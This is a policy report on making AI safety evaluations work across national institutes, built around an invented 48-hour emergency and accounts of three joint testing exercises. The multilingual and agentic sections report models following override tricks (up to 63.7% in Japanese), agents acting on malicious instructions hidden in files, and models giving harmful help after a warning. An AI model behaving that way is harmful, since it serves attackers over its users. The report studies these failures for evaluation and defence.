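# Making AI safety evaluations interoperable across national institutes before an emergency

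## What interoperable evaluations are, and who would use them

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to an AI model or system to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Since November 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to evaluate the most advanced models. These bodies mainly test whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it stays under human control. Each body works under its own laws and methods, but the models are sold in many countries, so a finding in one country often matters in another. Evaluations are interoperable when separate bodies can use each other's tests, results and reports without first renegotiating what they mean.

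### How an evaluation works

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a company's network. They build a simulated network, connect the model to it through ordinary hacking tools, write an instruction, and let the model work until it succeeds, stops or reaches a preset limit. They do this several times and count the successes. The protocol is the full set of choices about how to run the test, including the prompts, settings, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. Making these choices involves elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings to bring out the level of capability the testers want to measure. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. The evaluation log is the complete record of a run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls, settings and scores.

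A break-in is easy to score, because the model either reached the target file or didn't. Written answers are harder, and testers often hand them to an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The Australian government, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), describes automated evaluations as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement. It distinguishes them from red-team testing, where people try to make a model misbehave, and from agentic evaluations like the network example, where the model takes many steps with tools. Tests of dangerous capabilities tend to be agentic or to involve people, and these are much harder to repeat in another building than a multiple-choice quiz. (The Network of national institutes, introduced below, has so far written shared guidance only for the automated kind.)

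Testers also have to decide whether to test the model, which is the trained software, or the system, which is the product built around it. The system includes safeguards, the developer's measures to stop the model from giving harmful help. A test with the safeguards off measures what the model could do, while a test with them on measures what a customer could get from it. The results can be very different for the same product. A result has consequences when it reaches a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a company or government has said it will act.

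### What institutes do, and how they differ

"Institute" here means a government body that tests advanced AI. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such bodies as having an unusually broad mandate, covering basic technical research, guidance for industry and government, and work with companies to test models before release. In practice, the institutes differ considerably.

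The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It has priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and it has pre-deployment access, meaning permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also says that UK AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. It adds that most advanced models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

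The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the US commerce secretary told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI works with foreign institutes partly to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Partner institutes should therefore expect national interest to influence what CAISI shares. The European Union's AI Office differs in that it works under a statute. According to CSIS, the EU AI Act tasked the office with drawing up codes of practice for developers of models that took more than 10^25 computing operations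 to train.

Institutes also differ in their access to models. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argued that if institutes shared some of their results, all of them could stay informed even if only a few had models to test. This is probably the strongest reason for interoperability in ordinary times, and it is even stronger when time is short.

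### The Network

The forum in which institutes meet grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and interoperability has been a goal from the start. At the summit, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which commits them to "endeavouring to promote complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods. The statement also lists steps that governments "may" take, such as exchanging evaluations and monitoring safety incidents, but it does not require any country to answer another's urgent question.

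The United States chaired the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International…* lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but take part only through the EU. Three of the institutes had already run a first joint test and found that small differences in method could change the results.

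In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "Safety" from the Network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The membership had not changed by July 2026, when the Network met again in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China has never been a member.

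Adan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Network was better understood as a group of separate entities than as a single one. It has since acquired a coordinator and a first guidance document, but much of the cooperation is still between pairs of governments. UK AISI made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 on best practice and sharing research findings, and the UK issued a joint statement with Germany, a non-member, in June. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

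### Who gains, and who might object

Technical staff at other institutes would use interoperable results directly. Ministers, cyber security agencies and operators of hospitals or power grids would then have to act on them. Developers would also benefit. CSIS warned that proving a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often prohibitively expensive, and a result that several governments can interpret would spare developers some of that work and expense.

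Adan and colleagues recognized early on that sharing results has drawbacks. A company may be less willing to let an institute test its model voluntarily if it knows that other institutes will see the results. Governments may also not want to pass on findings about cyberattacks to every member of a ten-member group. The first problem is serious for an institute like UK AISI, whose access depends on companies' goodwill, because sharing results widely could leave it with fewer results to share.

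### Interoperability and its neighbours

Writers on AI governance often use several words for roughly one idea. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) divides interoperability into a technical part, the connection between different systems or platforms, and a regulatory part, the intentional overlap and consistency between rules. It treats "harmonization", "overlap" and "similarity" as effectively the same concept. That is precise enough for a company trying to make sense of many sets of rules, but an institute with two days to act needs finer distinctions, because it can have one of these things and lack the one it needs.

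Comparability is the narrower property that two results can be compared directly because they measure the same thing in the same way. If one institute gives a model a single attempt at each hacking exercise and reports 20% success, and another allows ten attempts and reports 89%, the model may be equally capable in both tests. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The figures are not comparable, but anyone who knows the number of attempts can still use both. In other fields, laboratories check comparability with a proficiency test, in which many of them measure the same sample and compare their answers.

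Reproducibility means that someone else who repeats the test gets the same result. For example, if an institute publishes its code and prompts and a university team runs them a month later, the team should get the same score, allowing for chance variation. In February 2026 the Network's members agreed that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail to make this possible, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Reproducibility is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a result is correct, because a faulty scoring rule can produce the same error each time the test is run.

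Standardisation means agreeing to do something the same way, as when all ten members adopt the same report form. It usually helps institutes work together, but they can also do so with different forms if each can read the other's. Institutes that share a form can still misunderstand each other if one writes "severe" where another would write "moderate".

Mutual recognition goes furthest, because it is an agreement to act on another body's result without repeating the test. Japan, for example, would accept a Canadian result instead of testing the model again. *Safer together*, an article published on the OECD's AI site shortly before the San Francisco meeting, recommended mutual recognition to the Network as a way to avoid duplicated work and reduce developers' costs. It also warned that institutes that rely on each other in critical areas could be badly affected if a diplomatic dispute ended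 the cooperation. Interoperability requires only that the receiving institute understand the result well enough to use it, and the institute remains free to disagree.

### Four layers

A result can fail to cross a border for quite different reasons, and it helps to separate them into layers.

The technical layer concerns whether one institute can run another's test. Institute A's simulated network has to start on institute B's machines, and A's logs have to open in B's software. Shared tools help, such as Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI has made free for anyone to use and build on.

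At the semantic layer, institutes have to mean the same thing by the same words. If A writes that a model attacked a network "autonomously", it may mean that no human helped after the first instruction. B may take it to mean that the model also started without a password or a foothold inside the network, which is a far more alarming claim.

The procedural layer covers who calls whom, and when. Staff at institute A need to know who at institute B can receive a sensitive finding on a Saturday night, and staff at B need to know who will answer their questions.

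The legal layer concerns whether the law and A's contracts permit sharing. A may have tested the model under a confidentiality agreement with the developer, or its government may have classified the result.

A failure at any one layer is enough to keep another institute from using the result. For example, a flawless log won't help in an emergency if A's lawyers need a week to release it. The Network's published work mostly covers the technical and semantic layers. *Safer together* proposed protocols for data-sharing and emergency communication in 2024, but in February 2026 the members still listed what information to share as an open question.

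### What counts as an emergency

An emergency here means a situation in which a government must decide before its institute could complete a fresh evaluation. Another institute's result can help only if there is enough time to receive, understand and check it before the decision is due. Interoperability is, in effect, work done beforehand to shorten the time those steps take.

On this definition, the same event can be an emergency for one institute and routine for another that already has the model and a working test environment. The trigger might be a test result alone, or it might be an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or, in a near miss, could have but did not. The UK Cabinet Office says in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents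 governments are designed to handle.

### An invented case: 48 hours

In this invented example, Institute A tests a model that is already on sale in several countries. With safeguards off, the model breaks into a well-defended simulated company network in six out of ten runs, with no human help. A's staff suspect that a determined customer could get round the safeguards. Institute B, in another country, can use the model only as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on, and has no test network of similar difficulty. Within 48 hours, B must advise its government whether to warn hospitals and power companies, press the developer to restrict the model, or wait. B would need several weeks to negotiate access and build its own test.

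Something partly similar happened in Britain in April 2026. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, and reported an unprecedented capability for attack. It stressed that the tests were controlled and that the model had been given explicit instructions and access, according to the trade publication Computing in *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. That same week, two ministers warned business leaders that new models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Those ministers and the testers belonged to the same government, whereas B's ministers would be relying on testers outside their own.

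To give useful advice, B needs the following from A:

1. The exact name and version of the model, and whether customers in B's country are buying that same version.
2. A description of the test: what the simulated network contained, whether anyone was defending it, and what access and instructions the model had at the start.
3. The protocol, including tools, attempts, elicitation and spending on computation. UK AISI has itself warned that nobody should interpret a model's cyber risk without the compute budget behind the estimate, and that cheap tests may understate it, as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).
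4. The results run by run, with the scoring method and at least some of the logs. Six successes in ten is a small sample.
5. A's own judgement, kept apart from the data: which threshold it thinks the model has crossed, whose threshold that is, and how sure A is.
6. What A knows about the safeguards, about any misuse so far, and about what the developer has heard and plans to do.
7. Terms of handling. B has to know whether it may show the material to ministers, to its cyber security agency, or to the hospitals.
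8. The telephone number of someone who worked on the test and will pick up during those 48 hours.

The fourth item is awkward to share because logs of a successful attack are A's best evidence but are also close to a set of instructions. Canada's institute has argued for openness about methods combined with "selective disclosure", which means withholding details that others could misuse, such as cyber datasets. If A applies that rule strictly and sends only its conclusion, B can either pass it on as a foreign opinion or adopt it on trust, which would be mutual recognition without an agreement. A might do better to send one redacted log from a successful run, which B's specialists could read in an afternoon to see whether the model did the difficult steps itself.

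## Why two institutes get different results from the same model

Suppose Institute B does find a way to rerun Institute A's test, and the model breaks in three times out of ten instead of six. B's staff would have to decide whether A made a mistake, whether they made one themselves, or whether the two results are consistent. The results might well be consistent, because if the model's true success rate were 50%, two institutes making ten runs each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the gap could also come from a setting that nobody wrote down.

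Members of the Network studied this problem in three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The models they used are now obsolete, but the testers cared more about why the scores differed than about the scores themselves.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the British and Singaporean institutes and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, all tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had released the model for anyone to download a few months earlier. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the institutes chose easy public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, because they wanted to practise testing together.

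One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model still scored 96.4% in the US test, 94.8% in the UK test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test.

The teams then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. A parser is the program that picks the final answer out of the model's text, and a token limit caps how much text the model may write (a token is a word or part of one). If the cap cuts off the reasoning too early, or the parser looks in the wrong place, a correct solution counts as wrong. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which showed that parsing and token limits had caused more than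 six points of the original difference.

That left the UK 1.6 points below the US. The Network published those scores with margins of ±0.6 and ±0.5 but didn't define the margins. They fit one standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's standard test set, this gives 0.6 points for the UK and 0.5 for the US. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

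This calculation assumes that each institute drew its own sample of questions, but they used the same ones. The gap is about 21 questions. If the British run also missed half of the questions that the American run missed, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. The remaining difference is therefore probably real, and the UK's different worked examples may explain it. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would settle the matter, and that takes minutes once both logs are on one computer.

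The teams deliberately varied their prompts on a second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0. The model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which have no answer in the text. The score, F1, combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall R (how much of the right answer the model gave) as 2PR/(P + R).

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
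|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the benchmark | 82.7 |

If SQuAD measured a dangerous skill and governments had agreed to act at a score of 80, the model would have crossed the line only in the United States. The published margins of 0.3 and 0.4 are far too small for chance to explain the gap between the British and American scores. Debugging would not close it either, because each institute correctly measured what the model did with its own prompt. Averaging the three scores would give 77.8 and hide the fact that one of them passed the threshold. For a danger threshold, the highest score should count most, since it comes closest to what a determined user could get out of the model. However, the American team had spent extra time tuning its prompt to this benchmark, so some of the gain might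 disappear on other questions.

### The second test: ten languages

The US team also ran a multilingual benchmark in the pilot, and the model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The second test, presented in Paris in February 2025, examined that problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full English set had about 700 prompts, most of them requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the models and used a third model to judge the answers, and speakers of each language then checked the verdicts by hand.

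Human reviewers found the two models' answers acceptable 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. The judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. For example, one user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

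Japan's institute published counts that are the exercise's best evidence of how much the scorer matters. Of 400 answers from one model, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable. The judge found 41 unacceptable, all of which the humans had also rejected. It therefore missed about half of the bad answers and rated 90% of the model's answers acceptable, compared with 80% for the human reviewers. With the other model, it caught only 11 of 30 bad answers. A larger test would not cancel out errors that all run in one direction. The true disagreement may have been greater, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while deciding on their own.

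*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics from a judge's raw scores, which it describes as normal practice. The alternative is to have people score a sample of the answers, measure the judge's error on that sample and correct the total. In the Japanese case, a random sample of 100 answers would have contained about ten that the judge wrongly accepted, enough to show that the judge was too lenient.

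Translation can also change what a test measures. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, assessed the answers under the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would help violate T. S. Eliot's copyright, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt didn't ask for anything illegal. One of the models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Reviewers also disagreed when the model gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection. Only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. A Korean reviewer changed their mind after reading the same answer a second time.

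Still, many of the differences between languages were real. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the model wrote. Tricks to override instructions worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. An institute that tested only in English would have missed a serious weakness, even if it had fixed its settings carefully.

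The exercise also had a cyber security half, led by the UK. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this time the members agreed on their prompts before they started and all used the same software, Inspect. They found that this shortened the review and that they no longer had to reconcile logs afterwards, as they did in the pilot.

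### The third test: agents, fraud and leaks

The third exercise moved from chat to agentic evaluations. The institutes presented it in Vancouver in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the full account. In the half led by Singapore, two agents worked with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were open requests for fraud or private data. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, and others were risky because they were vague, such as a request to send a document to someone who shares a name with another contact. An agent passed if it refused the harmful tasks and handled the others safely.

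Model A passed 57% of the tasks in English, 51% in French, 48% in Hindi and 47% in Farsi. Model B passed 24%, 35%, 26% and 21% in the same languages. Across all nine languages, the averages were about 46% and 23%. English was the safest language for Model A but not for Model B. With 156 tasks and one run of each, the chance error in a score near 50% is about eight points either way. Many of the gaps between languages are therefore too small to mean much.

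Agents didn't always pass a test because they had good judgement. When the user was innocent but a file contained a malicious instruction, both agents did better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the agents were less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, since their tools also failed more often in Farsi. It expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Two institutes could therefore get the same score and both mistake poor Farsi for good judgement.

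Institutes can even report the same results differently. Model A's English pass rate is 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. Annotators could mark a task "not applicable" when a technical failure made it impossible to judge, and counting those tasks in one total but not the other would be enough to explain the gap. For example, 89 passes are 57.1% of 156 tasks but 60% of 148.

Two models served as judges, and human reviewers worked from a sheet that didn't show the models' verdicts. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the judges disagreed with the reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and on 36% and 41% in the worst cases. Both judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers but were stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would work for every language. The judges sometimes misunderstood a task completely, for example by classing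 a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

### What moves a hacking score

The other half of the third test is closest to A's simulated break-in. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models, E and F, on security puzzles that require finding a hidden string of text. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The puzzles came from two sets, Cybench, which has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. The United States didn't take part, but the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

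All three institutes began with the same settings: ten attempts at each puzzle, at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a temperature of 0.7, and tools for running commands and Python programs. They then changed one setting at a time.

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by 39%, although the model tried more than twice as many different commands. Model F's score barely moved. Seah and colleagues suggest that other settings explain the difference, because F could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens at each step, while E had no such limit. Two institutes that both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore be running different tests. South Korea varied Model A's temperature from 0 to 1 in the fraud and leak tasks and found no significant effect, so a rule from one kind of test may not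 apply to another.

The list of key findings at the end of the report names Model F as the model that got worse at high temperatures, and UK AISI repeated this in its summary. The detailed results all point to Model E, so someone almost certainly swapped the labels. A specialist at another institute who read only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

The results on token limits were also easy to misread, because a model that often hit the limit didn't necessarily need a larger budget. Model E hit it in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the budget to 5 million tokens hardly improved its score. The logs showed that in 55% of all its attempts, E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. For both models, extra tokens had almost stopped helping before 1 million. Seah and colleagues recommend finding this point for a comparable model before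 the main test. The 1 million figure shouldn't guide tests today, since stronger models can make better use of a large budget.

Some puzzles were themselves faulty. One needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it in all ten attempts. Another gave the file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. Stronger models might have worked around many of them. Institutes that share a faulty puzzle will agree on a score that is too low.

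### One attempt or ten

On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles (57%) on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39 (49%). If an institute had given each model only one attempt at each puzzle, its results on about half of the puzzles would have depended partly on luck.

Testers can report the share of single attempts that succeed, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The 20% and 89% in the earlier hacking example were two such scores. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

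pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 30%, ten attempts succeed at least once 97% of the time.

If institute A reports only a model's average score on single attempts, institute B can't convert it into pass@10, the share of puzzles the model solves at least once in ten attempts. Suppose the model averages 30% on a set of ten puzzles. If it has a 30% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, its pass@10 is 97%. If it always solves three of them and never solves the other seven, its pass@10 is still 30%. B would need A's results for each puzzle to tell these cases apart.

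Even with the full results, B can calculate pass@5 in two ways. If a model succeeded in three attempts out of ten, putting 30% into the formula above gives 83%. The usual alternative is to calculate how often five attempts drawn from those ten would include a success. Only 21 of the 252 possible draws contain none, so the answer is 92%.

The right score depends on the danger. An attacker who can try again unnoticed needs to succeed only once, so pass@k is the better guide. If the first failure would alert the defenders, the single-attempt rate is closer to the real risk. Ten attempts also use twice the resources of five, and in this exercise the second five reduced uncertainty about the average only slightly.

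### When a score falls near the line

UK AISI staff have developed a statistical method for results like these, and the third test used it. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical threshold of 25% correct answers. Testers who have only a score must call a model harmless at 24.9% and dangerous at 25.1%, a distinction nobody would seriously defend. The paper proposes reporting the range of success rates that fit the data, which also lets testers estimate how likely the true rate is to be above the threshold.

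If A treats every success rate as equally likely before the test, its six successes in ten imply a 95% range of about 31% to 83% for the true rate, and a 73% probability that the true rate is above one half. With 60 successes in 100, that probability would be about 98%. The range and probability would be more useful to B's ministers than "six out of ten".

Real evaluations have more structure, with repeated attempts at each task, tasks grouped into benchmarks, and several models. HiBayES represents these levels in one model. In a simple version, the number of correct answers in group j follows a binomial distribution:

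correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j), with log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = g_j and g_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here n_j is the number of questions in group j, and p_j is the model's true success rate on them. The last term links the groups, because their values g_j all come from a shared distribution with mean μ and spread σ. The estimate for a group with little data therefore also uses data from the other groups and moves towards the shared mean.

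The grouping can change the headline figure a good deal. Luettgau and colleagues used results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most of them come from the easier group. HiBayES places overall performance midway between the two groups, at about 66%. Two institutes with identical data could therefore report scores 12 points apart. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that those that ignore such groupings can show differences between models that don't exist.

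The method requires analysts to choose prior assumptions and state them openly, but with little data, different assumptions can change the answer. One of the rules that Luettgau and colleagues give for comparing models is also doubtful. It treats two models as equivalent if one's range lies entirely within the other's, but a range from a handful of attempts can be wide enough to contain almost anything because the testers have so little data.

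In the third test, HiBayES showed that the choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any setting. Temperature had a clear effect on Model E, while changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on either model. The prompt result is limited evidence, because the institutes had time to try only two variations, and prompting appears to have moved a score by nine points in the pilot. A statistical model also can't find a broken parser by itself.

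### What two institutes could fix in 48 hours

Some of these differences would take an hour or two to remove. If A and B have both saved their outputs, they can run one parser over both sets without rerunning the model. They can also agree on how to count attempts and what to do with unclassifiable tasks. If A recorded the model version, temperature, token limit and tools, it can send them to B on half a page. According to the AI Security Institute, guidance that the Network completed in July 2026 covers such settings and the logging of results.

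Rerunning the test takes longer. Agents are slow, and the models' running time limited the third exercise to two variations of prompts and tools. In two days, B would do better to repeat only the runs where A's result looks surprising. If A's finding depended on written answers instead of a break-in, specialists could still score a sample by hand before the deadline.

Elicitation is much harder to speed up, and A may have spent weeks on it. If B copies A's prompts and tools, its score will probably move closer to A's, but B will also copy any mistake in A's tasks. To check A's finding independently, B would have to redo some of that work, and 48 hours isn't enough.

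Good translations take months to produce, and so do scoring rules that people in several countries apply the same way. More testing won't resolve a disagreement about what should count as harmful, because two countries may have different laws or tolerate different risks. Institute A can only state which standard it used and let institute B apply its own.

None of the three joint tests had an emergency deadline. In the pilot, specialists from three friendly governments met every week to compare a public model's results on public questions, and one team's first score was still more than six points too low.

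## Common test protocols, tools and result formats

Institute A could spare Institute B much of this detective work by sending a version of the test that B's computers can run, along with a full record of A's own run. This works only if the two have already agreed on compatible software and file formats. The Network's members have begun to do this, but mostly for tests much simpler than A's.

### Sending a test

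A's break-in test has six parts, and B has to receive or rebuild each of them. The task file contains the instruction to the model and the condition for success. The model connection links the test to the model, usually over the internet to a company's servers. The agent tools let the model type commands and read the replies. The sandbox is an isolated set of computers where the model can run those commands without affecting real systems. The scorer checks whether a run succeeded, and the log records the whole run and its score.

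UK AISI's *Inspect* has ready-made components for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding long conversations and having one model mark another's work. A task in Inspect joins a set of test items to a solver and a scorer. The solver is the code that handles everything between the question and the answer. It adds prompts or worked examples and, for an agent, keeps passing the results of each command back to the model until the run ends. Because the solver and the scorer are separate, one institute can write its own prompts and still mark the answers exactly as another did.

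The model is also set separately from the task. In UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, part of the software's reference manual, the function that starts a run has its own settings for the model, the web address that serves it, the sandbox and the solver. B could therefore run A's test on a different model by changing one line. In the 48-hour case this could mislead B, because B can connect only to the customer version. B's copy of the test would start normally and produce a score, but that score would be for the model with its safeguards on.

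The sandbox is the hardest part to move. A single hacking puzzle may need only one packaged machine that starts the same way anywhere, but a simulated company network needs many machines, each with accounts and files, and A may have built it around its own cloud provider. UK AISI allows people to supply additions to Inspect as separate packages, and B would also need any that A has written. B's staff could find out what is missing by running one harmless item from A's test a few months before any emergency.

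Singapore's counterpart is Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation. Moonshot users build a test as a "recipe", which combines a dataset, a scoring metric and an optional prompt template. They group recipes into "cookbooks" and reach each model through a connector. This suits large sets of questions, but A's staff would probably find Inspect better suited to a simulated network. Moving a dataset between the two is easy because it is little more than a table of questions and answers. However, a recipe isn't an Inspect task, so someone would have to rewrite the prompts and scoring, and could introduce a mistake.

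### What a log must hold

B can't rerun A's test in 48 hours, but it can audit it, which means reading what happened and judging whether A's conclusion follows. For that it needs A's logs. In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which includes a list of what evaluators should keep. Most of the items have a place in an Inspect log:

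| What a stranger needs to know | What the Network asks evaluators to keep | Where it goes in an Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | Model version and provider | "eval", with the task, model and time |
| Which code ran | Commit hash, an identifier for one exact state of the code | "eval" |
| How the testers prompted it | Prompt templates and settings such as temperature | "plan", with the solvers and model settings |
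| What it did | Inputs, outputs and interactions with the sandbox | "samples", one entry for each item |
| How the scorer marked it | Scoring settings, and logs of any LLM judge | "samples" |
| What the run was for | Labels for debugging, development and final runs | Optional tags and notes |
| Whether the run finished | No specific entry | "status": started, success or error |

The list includes the provider because several companies may serve the same downloadable model, and the Network warns that the model's abilities can differ materially between them. One company may accept only shorter inputs, and another may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. B could therefore buy access to a model with the right name but get a weaker version of it.

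Evaluators can easily forget to record the purpose of each run, which can change what a result means. Suppose institute A made thirty trial runs while it adjusted the prompts, then ten final ones. If the logs don't label which runs were which, institute B can't tell whether "six successes in ten" describes the final runs or the best ten of all forty. The Network also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and why.

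Agent logs can be very large. According to UK AISI's *inspect log*, the manual page for the log commands, Inspect saves them either in its own compact format or as JSON, a plain-text format that most programming languages can read. Staff can convert all the logs to JSON or open just the headers, without the individual test items. B could then check the model and settings within minutes of receiving the file, before its specialists start on the transcripts.

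Even a perfect log would meet only about half of B's needs, because it has no natural place for A's own judgement or the terms of handling. Those belong in a report sent with the log. Network members agreed in February 2026 that report templates are an effective way to make results repeatable, but the AI Security Institute notes that they could not agree on how flexible a template should be.

There is a good case for standardizing the first page of every evaluation report and leaving the format of the rest flexible. A hacking test and a study of biology students need different descriptions of method, but both reports can begin with the same few entries: the model and version, the question the test was meant to answer, the result with its uncertainty, whether safeguards were on, who may see the report, and whom to call. Officials who have read a few of these reports before an emergency will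 know where to find this information during one.

### Eight points of agreement

The disagreement over templates came out of the San Diego meeting of December 2025. The AI Security Institute published the results two months later as eight areas of consensus, which it describes as not exhaustive:

1. Evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
2. They should explain their methods and choices openly enough for others to repeat the work.
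3. They should decide whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and choose prompts and settings to suit.
4. They should check the quality of their work at the design stage and again at the results stage, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
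6. They should write the headline findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
7. They should give uncertainty estimates and design tests with real-world conditions in mind.
8. They should consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

A careful laboratory would do most of this anyway, and the members had learned some of it from problems in their joint tests. The fifth point would probably help B most. If A combined the results from its simulated network and a set of easy puzzles into one "cyber score", B could not tell which had caused the alarm. The sixth is useful because the people who decide whether to warn hospitals may read only the headline. The members did not agree on how soon an evaluator should report an alarming result, or to whom, and the list does not cover either question.

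### Guidance built on an American draft

The July guidance turns several of these principles into instructions for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models made by someone else. The Network started with automated tests because it expects new evaluators to begin with them. It also assumes they will use existing tests, so the guidance doesn't explain how to build new ones. A national institute can use much of the advice in an emergency, but the members didn't write it for that situation.

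The Network's guidance draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance follows the first two parts and leaves out most of the third.

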